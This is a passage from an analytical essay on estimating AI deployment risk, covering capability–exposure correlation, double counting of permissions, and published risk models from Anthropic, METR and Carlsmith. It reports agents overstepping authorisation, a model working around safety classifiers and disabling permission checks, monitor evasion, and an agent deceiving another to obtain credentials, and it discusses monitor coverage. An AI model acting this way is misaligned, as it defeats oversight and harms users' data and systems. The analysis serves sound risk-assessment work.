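Multiplying the overall averages, 0.097 and 0.25, gives 0.0243. Multiplying within each scenario before averaging raises the estimate to 0.0301, which accounts for the uncertain pace of the rollout but not for the mix of models. Multiplying separately for each model as well gives the true figure of 0.0547. Most of the error in this example therefore comes from ignoring the mix of models.

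Measuring the link across systems in use requires task-by-task records of which model ran and what it could access. These records can't directly show how a forecaster's uncertainties about capability and exposure are linked, because only one of the possible futures will happen. The forecaster could instead use past changes in capability and exposure, or ask experts how much exposure they would expect at a given level of capability. The elasticities measured from usage data mostly track growth over months, so they are more useful for a forecast than for estimating how permissions differ between the models in use today.

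In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each run of the simulation takes all its estimates from one randomly chosen expert. If an expert expects both high success rates and many attackers, both estimates are used in the same run. This preserves the correlation that comes from disagreement between experts, but it doesn't by itself account for the possibility that one expert's best guesses are too low for both factors at once.

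Omitting a given correlation causes a proportionally larger error when the factors' spreads grow relative to their averages, which may happen as AI capability increases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper that applies the method to nine cyber-risk models, found that the variance of the estimated risk grew with capability in almost all of them. This doesn't settle whether the error would grow, because variance usually increases whenever the average does, and the finding covers the overall risk rather than the separate factors.

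### An exposure figure from last year

An estimate can also be too low because its exposure figure is old, even if a company uses only one model at a time. Suppose capability, measured so that risk is proportional to it, multiplies by k in a year. Exposure follows with elasticity γ, as authority does in Choi's a(θ) = θ^γ, so it multiplies by k^γ. Risk is the product of the two and multiplies by:

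k × k^γ = k^(1+γ)

An assessor who updates capability but keeps last year's exposure will estimate that risk grew only by a factor of k, so the new estimate is too low by a factor of k^γ.

| Elasticity γ | Risk growth if capability doubles | Risk growth if capability rises tenfold | Risk growth with old exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.6 | 5 | 2 or 10 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 or 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 20 | 2 or 10 |
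| 1 | 4 | 100 | 2 or 10 |

The right k is the growth in success at the particular harmful action, so it differs between risks. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so they grow roughly tenfold in a year. A tenfold longer horizon might greatly increase the chance of completing a long cyberattack, but it would hardly change the chance of deleting a database, which takes one command.

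If exposure is the product of several factors, its elasticity with respect to capability is the sum of theirs. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 for the number of tasks, 0.3 for their length and 0.2 for the share done without review. The total is 1, so when capability doubles, exposure doubles too, although no factor grows by more than about 41 per cent. An assessor who looked at each change separately might think none of them large enough to justify a new exposure figure.

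How the error changes over time depends on how often the assessor updates the exposure figure. If capability doubles every year and γ is 0.5, an assessor who always uses the previous year's exposure underestimates the risk by the same factor of 1.4 each year. This error is easy to miss because the estimated growth rate is still correct. An assessor who never updates the figure underestimates the risk by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 2 after two years and 4 after four.

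The formula assumes that exposure responds to capability within the year. If deployers take a year longer to adjust and no better model arrives in the meantime, k falls to 1 but risk still grows by a factor of 1.4. The deployment overhang that Anthropic described would have this effect.

### Limits on the error

If more capable systems have less exposure, the error reverses and multiplying the averages makes the risk too high. Suppose the company in the two-model example swaps the permissions, so that the weak model has high permissions in 60 per cent of its tasks and the strong model in 10 per cent. The true risk is 0.0084, but the product of the averages is 0.0215, about 2.6 times too high. Something similar could happen with outside users when a developer withholds its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the error reverses only if more capable systems have less total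 exposure, not just less of one part of it. In Choi's model, a firm can deploy a better system less widely and still increase total exposure by giving it more authority.

A negative correlation can also make an organisation rank its risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses grids that combine coarse ratings for each factor, such as low, medium and high. Uncorrected negative correlations can make the rankings worse than random, and the ratings are too coarse to detect or correct the correlations. For example, if a company rates both models' permissions as "high", the grid shows no difference between them.

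Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high when any one of several events would be enough to cause harm. Suppose each of two agents has a 10 per cent chance of deleting a database this year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one deletion is 19 per cent. If they share a flaw and always fail together, the chance is 10 per cent. The expected number of deletions is 0.2 either way, so wrongly assuming independence matters if the estimator wants the chance of at least one deletion, but not if they want the expected number.

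*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested ways to bound the chance that an agent breaks a policy. When the researchers made no assumption about how the inputs were correlated, a simulation that treated them as independent underestimated the worst-case risk and missed violations. When they assumed medium or high correlation, a version that used each input's highest plausible probability overestimated the risk and raised too many false alarms.

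Permissions also have a maximum. The strong model in the example already has high permissions in 60 per cent of its tasks, so giving it high permissions in all of them would raise its risk by at most two thirds. If its success chance doubled and γ were 1, the formula would give a high-permission share of 1.2, but the share cannot exceed 1. Its risk would therefore grow by a factor of 3.3 instead of 4, and any further growth would come only from capability.

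The same ceiling limits the covariance. If X can't exceed 1, the average of CX can't exceed the average of C, so the product of the averages is too low by at most a factor of 1/E[X]. That limit is 6.7 in the original fleet, where the average high-permission share is 0.15, and falls to 1.1 if the average share is 0.9. Other parts of exposure may still increase. At the companies METR examined, agents typically had about the same permissions as the employees who launched them, but the employees could still give the agents more and longer tasks.

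The error disappears if each factor is conditional on the ones before it, as in the example of 100 deployments. Calculating the fleet's risk this way, with each model's own high-permission share and success chance, gives the true value of 0.0189.

Banks can treat wrong-way risk in a similar way. *Wrong-Way Risk Models* (2016) distinguishes a bank's ordinary expected exposure from its expected exposure given that the partner defaults. In the fleet, the equivalent is the share of successful attempts that involve high-permission tasks. That share is about 48 per cent, although high-permission tasks make up only 15 per cent of all tasks. Multiplying the average success chance, 0.039, by the 48 per cent share also gives 0.0189.

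*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes the probability of each step in an attack conditional on the success of the earlier steps, so multiplying these probabilities is sound. The number of attackers is not one of these steps, so multiplying it by the chance of success can still leave out the covariance between the two.

Each probability also has to match its condition exactly. Suppose the strong model's success chance of 0.3 is an average over all its tasks, and it succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts with high permissions and 15 per cent without them. The chance of success given both the strong model and high permissions is then 0.4, not 0.3, and the fleet's true risk is 0.0249. Separating the models would have removed most of the original error, but not the part that arises because high permissions make the strong model more likely to succeed.

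## How the same permissions get counted twice

Permissions affect capability scores, propensity results and incident rates. An estimator who multiplies any of these by a separate factor for permissions may count their effect twice.

It is easy to count the same permissions twice when adapting a test result to real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by factors estimated from deployment data. This is sound if the failure rate and the other factors measure different things. But test results usually already reflect some deployment choices, and some published lists, such as the one by Uuk and colleagues, place autonomy under capability.

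### How tools and test software change a score

To test an agent, evaluators must give a model tools, a limit on time or text, and an agent framework. The framework, also called a harness or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and determines when the run ends.

The table shows how the same model's score changed with its tools or framework. The first row comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page about a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected the next two results, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured the rest. All but the first are from programming tests.

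| Model | Test | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | No tools, then web search and code execution | 56.8% to 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Standard framework, then Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | General framework, then a coding framework | 12% to 46% |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Worst and best of three frameworks | 84.1% to 91.6% |
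| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Worst and best of three frameworks | 96.0% to 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Worst and best of three frameworks | 95.6% to 96.6% |

GPT-5's score nearly quadrupled, while GLM-5.3's barely changed, partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve almost every task with any framework, which leaves little room for improvement. Across the three models that Dan and colleagues tested, the choice of framework explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7 per cent.

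METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little effect. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with METR's own simple framework as with Claude Code, and quadrupling the amount of text it could process with Claude Code barely changed the result. But on SWE-bench Pro, the same model scored 9.5 points higher with Claude Code than with the standard framework. An estimator therefore can't assume a framework's effect on one set of tasks will carry over to another.

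Frameworks can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different frameworks ranked the same models, and the reliability ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research. Some reported effects may be partly noise, though. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the framework setting moved GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks out of 15, but a single run had noise of about two tasks.

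All three frameworks that Dan and colleagues compared let the agent run shell commands, so it could do much the same things in each, and comparing them doesn't quite measure the effect of permissions. Internet access made a bigger difference. On the original version of the benchmark, a leading model copied known solutions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, only 237 of those results held up. The other 114 equal about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

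Dan and colleagues treat this copying as cheating, which it is if the aim is to measure how well a model can program. In a risk estimate, the copying counts as part of what the agent can do with internet access, since the agent could look up ready-made attack code in the same way. The estimator only has to remember that the higher score includes that access.

Giving an agent more tools doesn't always raise its score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case at the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent. Whether more tools help or hurt therefore has to be measured on the tasks in question.

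### Permissions in propensity tests and incident rates

Propensity tests often give an agent more access than many deployers would, because the tester wants to see whether it will misuse that access. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks, each designed so that the agent could do something its user hadn't authorised. Agents took such actions in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and told the agent to consult a forum. The agent found the fix, but also posted the user's sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

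The researchers measured the 19.2 per cent rate when the agent already had access. If the rate carried over to a company where 30 per cent of tasks gave the agent similar access, multiplying it by 0.3, the chance that a task gives such access, would be correct. Raising the 19.2 per cent because the company's agents have broad access would count that access twice.

The rate is unlikely to apply directly to real deployments, because the researchers built the tasks from documented cases of agents overstepping. None of the 19 studies Uuk and colleagues reviewed had high external validity, meaning good evidence that the results apply to such deployments.

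The framework also affected propensity. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 per cent of runs with one framework and 18.9 per cent with another. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that how often a model misbehaved covertly depended on the goals and monitoring conditions in its instructions.

A propensity figure can already reflect human review in the same way. In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and 21.6 per cent of the rest, so the overall rate of 19.2 per cent already includes the effect of some consultation. If consultation caused the whole difference, the rate for agents that always consult would be 14.0 per cent. An estimator who instead multiplied 19.2 by 14.0/21.6 would get 12.4 per cent, which is too low because it counts the existing consultation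 twice.

Real users would probably offer less protection than the simulated user, which was set up to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed. The people in Anthropic's test stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

Incident rates reflect the conditions in which a model was used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during internal use, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broke permission checks, and in very rare cases launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (the model's individual outputs). That rate already reflects the autonomy Anthropic's staff gave the model, so an estimator applying it to another deployer needs to adjust for how much more or less autonomy that deployer grants. Adjusting for the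 new deployer's total autonomy would be wrong because it would count again permissions already reflected in the rate.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) adjusts incident counts for how widely each model is used, with a weight based on downloads and academic citations. Without this kind of adjustment, a popular model looks dangerous just because more people use it. But downloads don't show which permissions users granted, so the adjusted counts still include the exposure that comes from permissions.

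### Repeating an increase and repeating a discount

Suppose coding agents cause 2 incidents per 10,000 tasks when a person supervises them and 6 when they work unattended, so autonomy triples the rate. Someone estimating the unattended rate finds the figure of 6 in a report that doesn't mention supervision, mistakes it for the supervised rate and multiplies it by 3. The result is 18 per 10,000, three times the actual rate, because the figure of 6 already includes the effect of autonomy.

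Incident data often cover a mixture of uses. If unattended work has *m* times the supervised rate, and *a* is the share of tasks in the data that ran unattended, then:

average rate = supervised rate × [1 + (m − 1)a]

Multiplying this average by *m* overstates the unattended rate by the factor in square brackets. In the example, if half the tasks ran unattended, the average is 4 incidents per 10,000, and multiplying by 3 gives 12, twice the true rate. If the data don't show how much of the use was unattended, the estimate could be anywhere from the true rate to three times that rate.

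Repeating a discount has the opposite effect. Suppose harmful attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time when the agent has full tools and 12 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Sixty per cent of use has full tools, and attempts are equally common with and without them. The average success rate in the field is:

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.228

Multiplying this average by 0.6, on the grounds that only 60 per cent of use has full tools, gives 0.137. That is 40 per cent too low, because the average already accounts for use without full tools. Multiplying the full-tool rate of 0.30 by 0.6 gives 0.18, which is closer but still too low, because it leaves out the attempts that succeed without full tools.

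Counting a factor twice makes the result too high if the factor is above 1 and too low if it is below 1. Estimators who double count will therefore tend to overstate the risk if they use multipliers for autonomy and understate it if they score exposure from 0 to 1. An estimate that repeated both the 3 and the 0.6 would be too high by a factor of 3 × 0.6, or 1.8. Because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and a repeated increase can also offset a missing covariance, a plausible total is poor evidence that the estimator handled permissions correctly.

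Double counting can exaggerate the difference between two deployments even when it makes neither figure too high. Suppose the agent's success rate is 0.30 with full tools and 0.12 without them. If the estimator multiplies these rates by access scores of 1 and 0.4, the results are 0.30 and 0.048, so removing the tools appears to cut the risk by 84 per cent. But the success rates already reflect the loss of tools, so the true cut is 60 per cent if attempts remain equally common. The company would overestimate how much restricting the agent's tools reduces the risk.

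### When permissions belong in two factors

Permissions can also affect risk in two separate ways, and removing one of them as a duplicate would be a mistake. Suppose a company gives its agents wider access to its servers. The chance that a harmful attempt succeeds rises from 0.12 to 0.30, because the agents have better tools. The number of tasks in which an attempt is possible also rises, from 2,000 to 5,000 a year, because the agents can reach servers that were previously closed to them. The rate of attempts stays at one per 1,000 such tasks.

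| | Attempts per year | Success per attempt | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| After | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

The expected number of events rises by a factor of 6.25 (2.5 × 2.5). Both increases should be multiplied in, because the company has more attempts and a larger share of them succeed. An estimator who left one out because both came from the same decision would expect 0.6 events a year, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

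Counting both success per attempt and the increase in tasks isn't double counting, because success per attempt doesn't depend on the number of attempts and so can't already include that increase. In the earlier example of unattended agents, by contrast, the rate of 6 incidents per 10,000 tasks already included autonomy's full effect on the rate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tells assessors to consider both how often the opportunity for each step arises and how one step affects the chance of the next.

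In Choi's model of a firm, the scope of deployment also has a real double effect, because it raises both the chance of a breach and the damage from one. In the earlier example with a capability of 4, the firm had a scope of 3, security spending of 9 and an expected loss of 12. If it doubles its scope without spending more on security, the chance of a breach rises from 25 to 40 per cent and the damage doubles from 48 to 96. The expected loss is then 38.4, or 3.2 times as much. Someone who removed scope from the breach probability to avoid counting it twice would calculate that the loss only doubles.

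Frameworks can also affect both capability and exposure through their cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the same model's pass rate differed by no more than 8 points between frameworks, but it processed up to 40 times as much text per solved task in some frameworks as in others. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test on investment banking work, also found that the framework affected quality modestly and running time greatly. If cost limits how much work a company gives its agents, a cheaper framework could greatly increase the number of tasks while barely changing the capability score.

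Permissions may also affect the size of the harm. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, limits on affordances and permissions should reduce the risk, severity and persistence of harm from a loss of control. At PocketOS, for example, an agent that couldn't reach the backups might have been just as likely to delete the database, but the company could have restored it sooner.

### A test for overlap

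To check a product of factors for overlap, the estimator can list what the tester held fixed when measuring each factor, including the tools, permissions, time limit, safeguards and human review. The estimator then asks whether changing the permissions alone would change each factor. If only one factor would change, the product doesn't count permissions twice. If several would change, each of them should measure a different step towards the harm, such as an attempt, its success or the resulting loss. The estimator should remove any factor that only adjusts for permissions already reflected in another.

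| Figure | Permissions when measured | Would changing permissions alone change it? | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 0.30 | Full tools | Yes | Apply it only to attempts with full tools |
| Success rate of 0.228 | Full tools in 60% of use | Yes | Add no further factor for tools |
| 6 incidents per 10,000 tasks | Unattended use | Yes | Multiply by the number of unattended tasks, with no autonomy multiplier |
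| 5,000 tasks a year with server access | Access the company has granted | Yes | Multiply by a rate per task measured with the same access |
| Cost of one hour's outage | Not relevant | No | Multiply by the expected hours of outage |

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, builds the first part of this test into the formula for expected loss:

expected loss = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

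Here *A* is the whole configured system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. *F* is a failure, *H* is harm resulting from it, and *S* is the severity of that harm. The three terms are the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm, and the average severity if it does. Permissions can affect all three terms without being counted twice, because all three refer to the same configuration. The formula no longer holds if the failure rate comes from a test with full tools and the other terms come from a restricted deployment.

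Srivastava also suggests recording the configuration with each piece of evidence, so that a deployer who changes the permissions can see which results need a review or a new test. The method is still a specification, and Srivastava hasn't tested whether it leads to better decisions. But even a short note of the permissions would have prevented the mistake with the unattended agents.

Some published assessments already give part of this information. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances". A deployer who gave the model much wider access would need to recheck that judgement before relying on it.

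The test also works for safeguards. Anthropic's system card identifies which results come from Mythos 5.1 and which from Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. An estimate for Fable 5.1 may need a discount for the stricter safeguards if it starts from a Mythos 5.1 result, but not if it starts from a Fable 5.1 result, which already includes their effect.

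## How published risk models treat exposure

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an early and widely read estimate of catastrophic AI risk, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made each factor conditional on the ones before it. This avoids the error that comes from multiplying separate averages. Later models include exposure at different points, and one leaves it out.

### Carlsmith's six premises

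Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
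| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
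| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith first published that figure in 2021 and had raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

Deployment affects three of the premises. The second covers the incentive to deploy, the third includes how attractive a flawed system looks to a deployer, and the fourth covers what happens once a system is in use. Each premise describes a different step towards the harm, so deployment isn't double counted.

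Carlsmith's second premise links capability to exposure. It gives an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to deploy capable systems if building them is feasible. Nobody has an incentive to deploy systems that can't be built, so the overall chance is the 65 per cent chance of feasibility multiplied by 80 per cent, or 52 per cent. Using 52 per cent instead of 80 when multiplying the premises' probabilities would count the doubt about feasibility twice and lower the final estimate from 5.1 to 3.3 per cent.

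Carlsmith's premises don't specify exposure, meaning how many systems companies deploy and with what permissions. The fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, with a damage threshold of a trillion dollars. Exposure affects his estimate only through the probabilities he assigns to the fourth and fifth premises.

This makes the fifth premise easy to get wrong. In an invented example that keeps Carlsmith's averages, narrow and wide deployment are equally likely once the first three premises hold:

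| | Chance of premise 4 | Chance of premise 5, given 4 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow deployment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Wide deployment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.31 |

The product of the two averages is 0.26, but the true chance that both the fourth and fifth premises hold is 0.31. If the fourth has come true, deployment was probably wide, so the fifth has a probability of 0.31/0.65, or 0.48. This raises the final estimate from 5.1 to 6.1 per cent. To estimate the fifth premise's probability correctly, an estimator has to assume that deployed systems have already done serious damage, and then consider how much access companies must have given them.

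An increase of a fifth is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate. Carlsmith himself doubled the estimate when he changed his mind. The conditional structure is sound, but it only helps if whoever assigns the probabilities estimates each one assuming the earlier premises are true.

### Anthropic's occurrence, harm and mitigation

AI developers assess systems they already use, so they can observe exposure instead of forecasting it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* focused on deployment within the company or a major government. The evidence about Claude Opus 4 gave strong reassurance about harms that would require the model to act reliably for a long time without being detected, but less about harms from a single action.

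Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the link between capability and exposure but doesn't quantify it. The report considers sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. In its two illustrative cases, this harm is very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work, but "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out significant technical work with very little oversight.

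Anthropic says that models about as capable as its own research scientists would probably work in the second way. It therefore expects deployers to relax oversight as capability rises. But both capability and review differ between the two cases, so a reader can't tell how much of the added risk comes from each, or how much a company would gain by keeping its review strict after an upgrade.

The February assessment focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most. Assessing one model in the conditions where it is used avoids the averaging error in the two-model fleet. Anthropic knew less about how governments and other companies would use the model, so this advantage applies mostly to harms that start inside Anthropic.

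In August's *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic replaced the two cases with an explicit decomposition. It defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards don't prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic divides the risk into three types and factors each one as:

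risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm given occurrence × fraction of harm unmitigated

"Known" misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, while "context-dependent" misalignment needs conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The report argues for a verbal rating of the factors, not a number:

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Mitigation |
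|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Occurrence is very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The decomposition has no separate factor for exposure, but exposure affects all three factors. More tasks mean more computations that could be misaligned, which raises the probability of occurrence. Wider permissions increase the harm a misaligned computation can do. Less review and monitoring increases the fraction that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, true but not obviously useful. It is true only if each factor is conditioned and weighted correctly, and the third factor is the easiest to get wrong.

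Suppose a model takes ten misaligned actions. Nine happen in closely watched tasks with few permissions, where each would do 1 unit of harm and safeguards prevent 90 per cent of it. The tenth happens in a loosely watched task with broad permissions, where it would do 91 units and safeguards prevent only 20 per cent. On average, 17 per cent of an action's harm gets through. But 73.7 of the 100 total units get through, because most of the harm comes from the action that safeguards handle worst. An assessor who used 17 per cent as the unmitigated fraction would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 4.3. Deployers create this pattern when they give their most trusted models more access and less supervision.

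The third factor also has to assume that the misalignment really occurred. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated, on the grounds that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it. That is a point about conditional probability, and an invented example shows how much it can matter:

| | Chance of this case | Chance of pervasive misalignment | Fraction unmitigated |
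|---|---|---|---|
| Detection works as believed | 90% | 1% | 20% |
| Detection is much weaker | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 26% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.49 per cent, while multiplying within each row and then averaging gives 0.98 per cent. If pervasive misalignment has occurred, weak detection is much more likely than it seemed beforehand, and the expected unmitigated fraction rises from 26 to 52 per cent.

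Anthropic makes some allowance for this by calling mitigation "likely" for the other two types and only "somewhat likely" for this one. It also acknowledges that much of its argument depends on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence). If that claim is wrong, several others fail too. Greater capability could therefore weaken review even if the deployer supervises the model exactly as before. Anthropic's claims together implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk as low rather than very low because of the added uncertainty.

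Anthropic's case that reversible harms inside the company are mitigated has four steps, each conditional on the one before. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would notice at least one, and Anthropic would then prevent the harm. In this argument, more exposure has an advantage, because each extra attempt gives Anthropic another chance to catch the model.

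The size of the advantage depends on whether the chances are independent. If a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each of 20 independent attempts, the chance of noticing at least one is 88 per cent. But all 20 attempts might happen in the same kind of workflow, with a 50 per cent chance that no monitor covers it and a 20 per cent chance of noticing each attempt if one does. The average chance per attempt is still 10 per cent, but the chance of noticing at least one drops to 49 per cent. This could happen if staff give a new model new kinds of work before anyone extends the monitoring to cover them.

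Exposure can also make misalignment more likely. Mowshowitz points out that context-dependent misalignment might appear when a model has enough leverage to gain a lot. In that case, a test that withheld such leverage would produce a reassuringly low occurrence rate, and the misalignment would appear mainly where permissions made it most harmful. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how misalignment could also spread between AI systems while they are in use. According to the article, this risk should grow as systems become more capable and companies let them keep more information between tasks, for example through persistent memory. An occurrence rate measured on short, separate tasks would not capture this spread.

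The assessment also changed which harms it covers. In February, the threat included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes by April, when it assessed Mythos Preview, and the August report excludes them too. An agent that deleted a database because it misread an instruction would probably fall outside the newer definition. Such accidents become more frequent when agents get more tasks and permissions, so the August rating leaves out part of the harm that grows with exposure. Even so, the rating rose from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" in August.

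The August assessment covers only models that existed by 15 July 2026 and describes the risk at the exposure they had then. Readers would make the old-exposure error if they applied its rating to later models, or to the same models after staff had given them more freedom. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section using only Anthropic's internal version of it, so they had no separate data on how staff used the models.

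### Means, motive and opportunity

METR divides the risk from AI agents used inside AI developers into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and exposure. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR and Anthropic both frame the risk around all three being present together.

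Permissions fit most naturally under opportunity, as does the absence of mandatory review that METR found at the four companies it examined. But some permissions can also count as means. Permission to run shell commands, for example, can give an AI agent both a tool for an attack and access to the servers. A score that multiplied means by opportunity could therefore count that permission twice.

Checking whether means and opportunity are present together helps avoid overestimating risk, as long as the assessor checks one agent at a time. Suppose a company's strongest model has the means but runs in isolation, while a weaker model has broad access but lacks the means. The company has both means and opportunity, but no single agent does, so rating each separately for the whole company would overstate the risk. If staff then connected the strongest model to the servers, the risk would rise sharply,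 but the two ratings might not change. METR rightly asked about both the companies' strongest internal models and how staff used them.

### A score without an exposure factor

Huang and colleagues turn a similar three-part idea into a number:

LoC = M × C × E

LoC is the loss-of-control score, M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is monitoring evasion. The researchers split the three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measured them with 29 evaluation tasks. They multiply the factors because they consider the risk high only when motive, capability and weak control occur together.

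To check whether the score predicts anything, the researchers built 400 test cases from 20 scenarios in contained environments, each with 20 variants. In one scenario, an agent that needs more memory on a shared computer can free some by shutting down another agent's process. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not detect this when reviewing the record afterwards.

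Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, with a wide 95 per cent interval of about 0.54 to 0.95 because there were so few models. Across all 260 pairs of a model and a scenario, the correlation was 0.57, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four groups of scenarios. The score is therefore a better guide to which models fail most overall than to which will fail in a particular scenario. The researchers also found that capability alone couldn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, which the researchers attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion.

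None of the three factors measures deployment exposure. Autonomy appears under C, where it means the ability to sustain goal-directed action without human intervention, not a deployer's decision to allow it. E comes closest because it concerns control, but it measures how well a model evades one kind of monitor, not whether a deployer uses any monitor. Two companies running the same model would get the same score even if one kept it in a sandbox and the other gave it passwords to live systems.

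The scenarios gave every model the same opportunities and the same monitor, so exposure couldn't account for any of the differences in failure rates. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that exposure is unimportant in real use, where it could account for a great deal. If one model fails twice as often as another in the scenarios, and a company gives it three times as many unattended tasks of that kind, it will cause about six times as many failures. Someone who compared only the scores would expect twice as many, or fewer if the company restricted the more dangerous model.

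Multiplying the score by a separate exposure factor would count some of the exposure twice unless the estimator first removed the overlap. Suppose a model evades the test monitor in 30 per cent of harmful runs, and a company uses no monitor. The evasion figure for that company should be 100 per cent, because it has no monitor to catch harmful runs. Keeping the 30 per cent would make the estimate too low, and multiplying it by a factor for weak monitoring would correct it only if that factor happened to be 100/30. The estimator should replace E with a figure for the company's own monitoring, keep the ability to work alone in C, and count the unattended tasks separately.

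A company's list of permissions may understate what an agent can access. In one scenario, a customer support agent has no direct access to a database of credentials, but a second agent on the same platform can read every file. In an example run, the first agent gave a false reason for needing the second agent's session token, obtained it and used it to have the database copied. A more capable or more persuasive agent may be better at this, so its real access could grow with capability even if its own permissions stay fixed.

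A correlation of 0.84 also doesn't show that the factors should be multiplied. If all three scores tend to be higher in riskier models, adding them might predict average failure rates about as well. Testing whether the factors multiply requires an experiment that removes one factor while keeping the others.

### What a factorial experiment can test

In a hypothetical factorial experiment, researchers run an agent 1,200 times under different combinations of three conditions: whether it is under pressure, whether constraints are missing and whether an unsafe action is available. Loss of control never occurs when the unsafe action is unavailable, but it occurs in 55 per cent of runs when the action is available and constraints are missing.

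No failures occurred in runs without the action, as a model that multiplies the risk factors predicts. If the factors added instead, pressure and missing constraints should cause some failures even without the action. If half the runs lack the action, seeing no failures in those 600 puts their true failure rate below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

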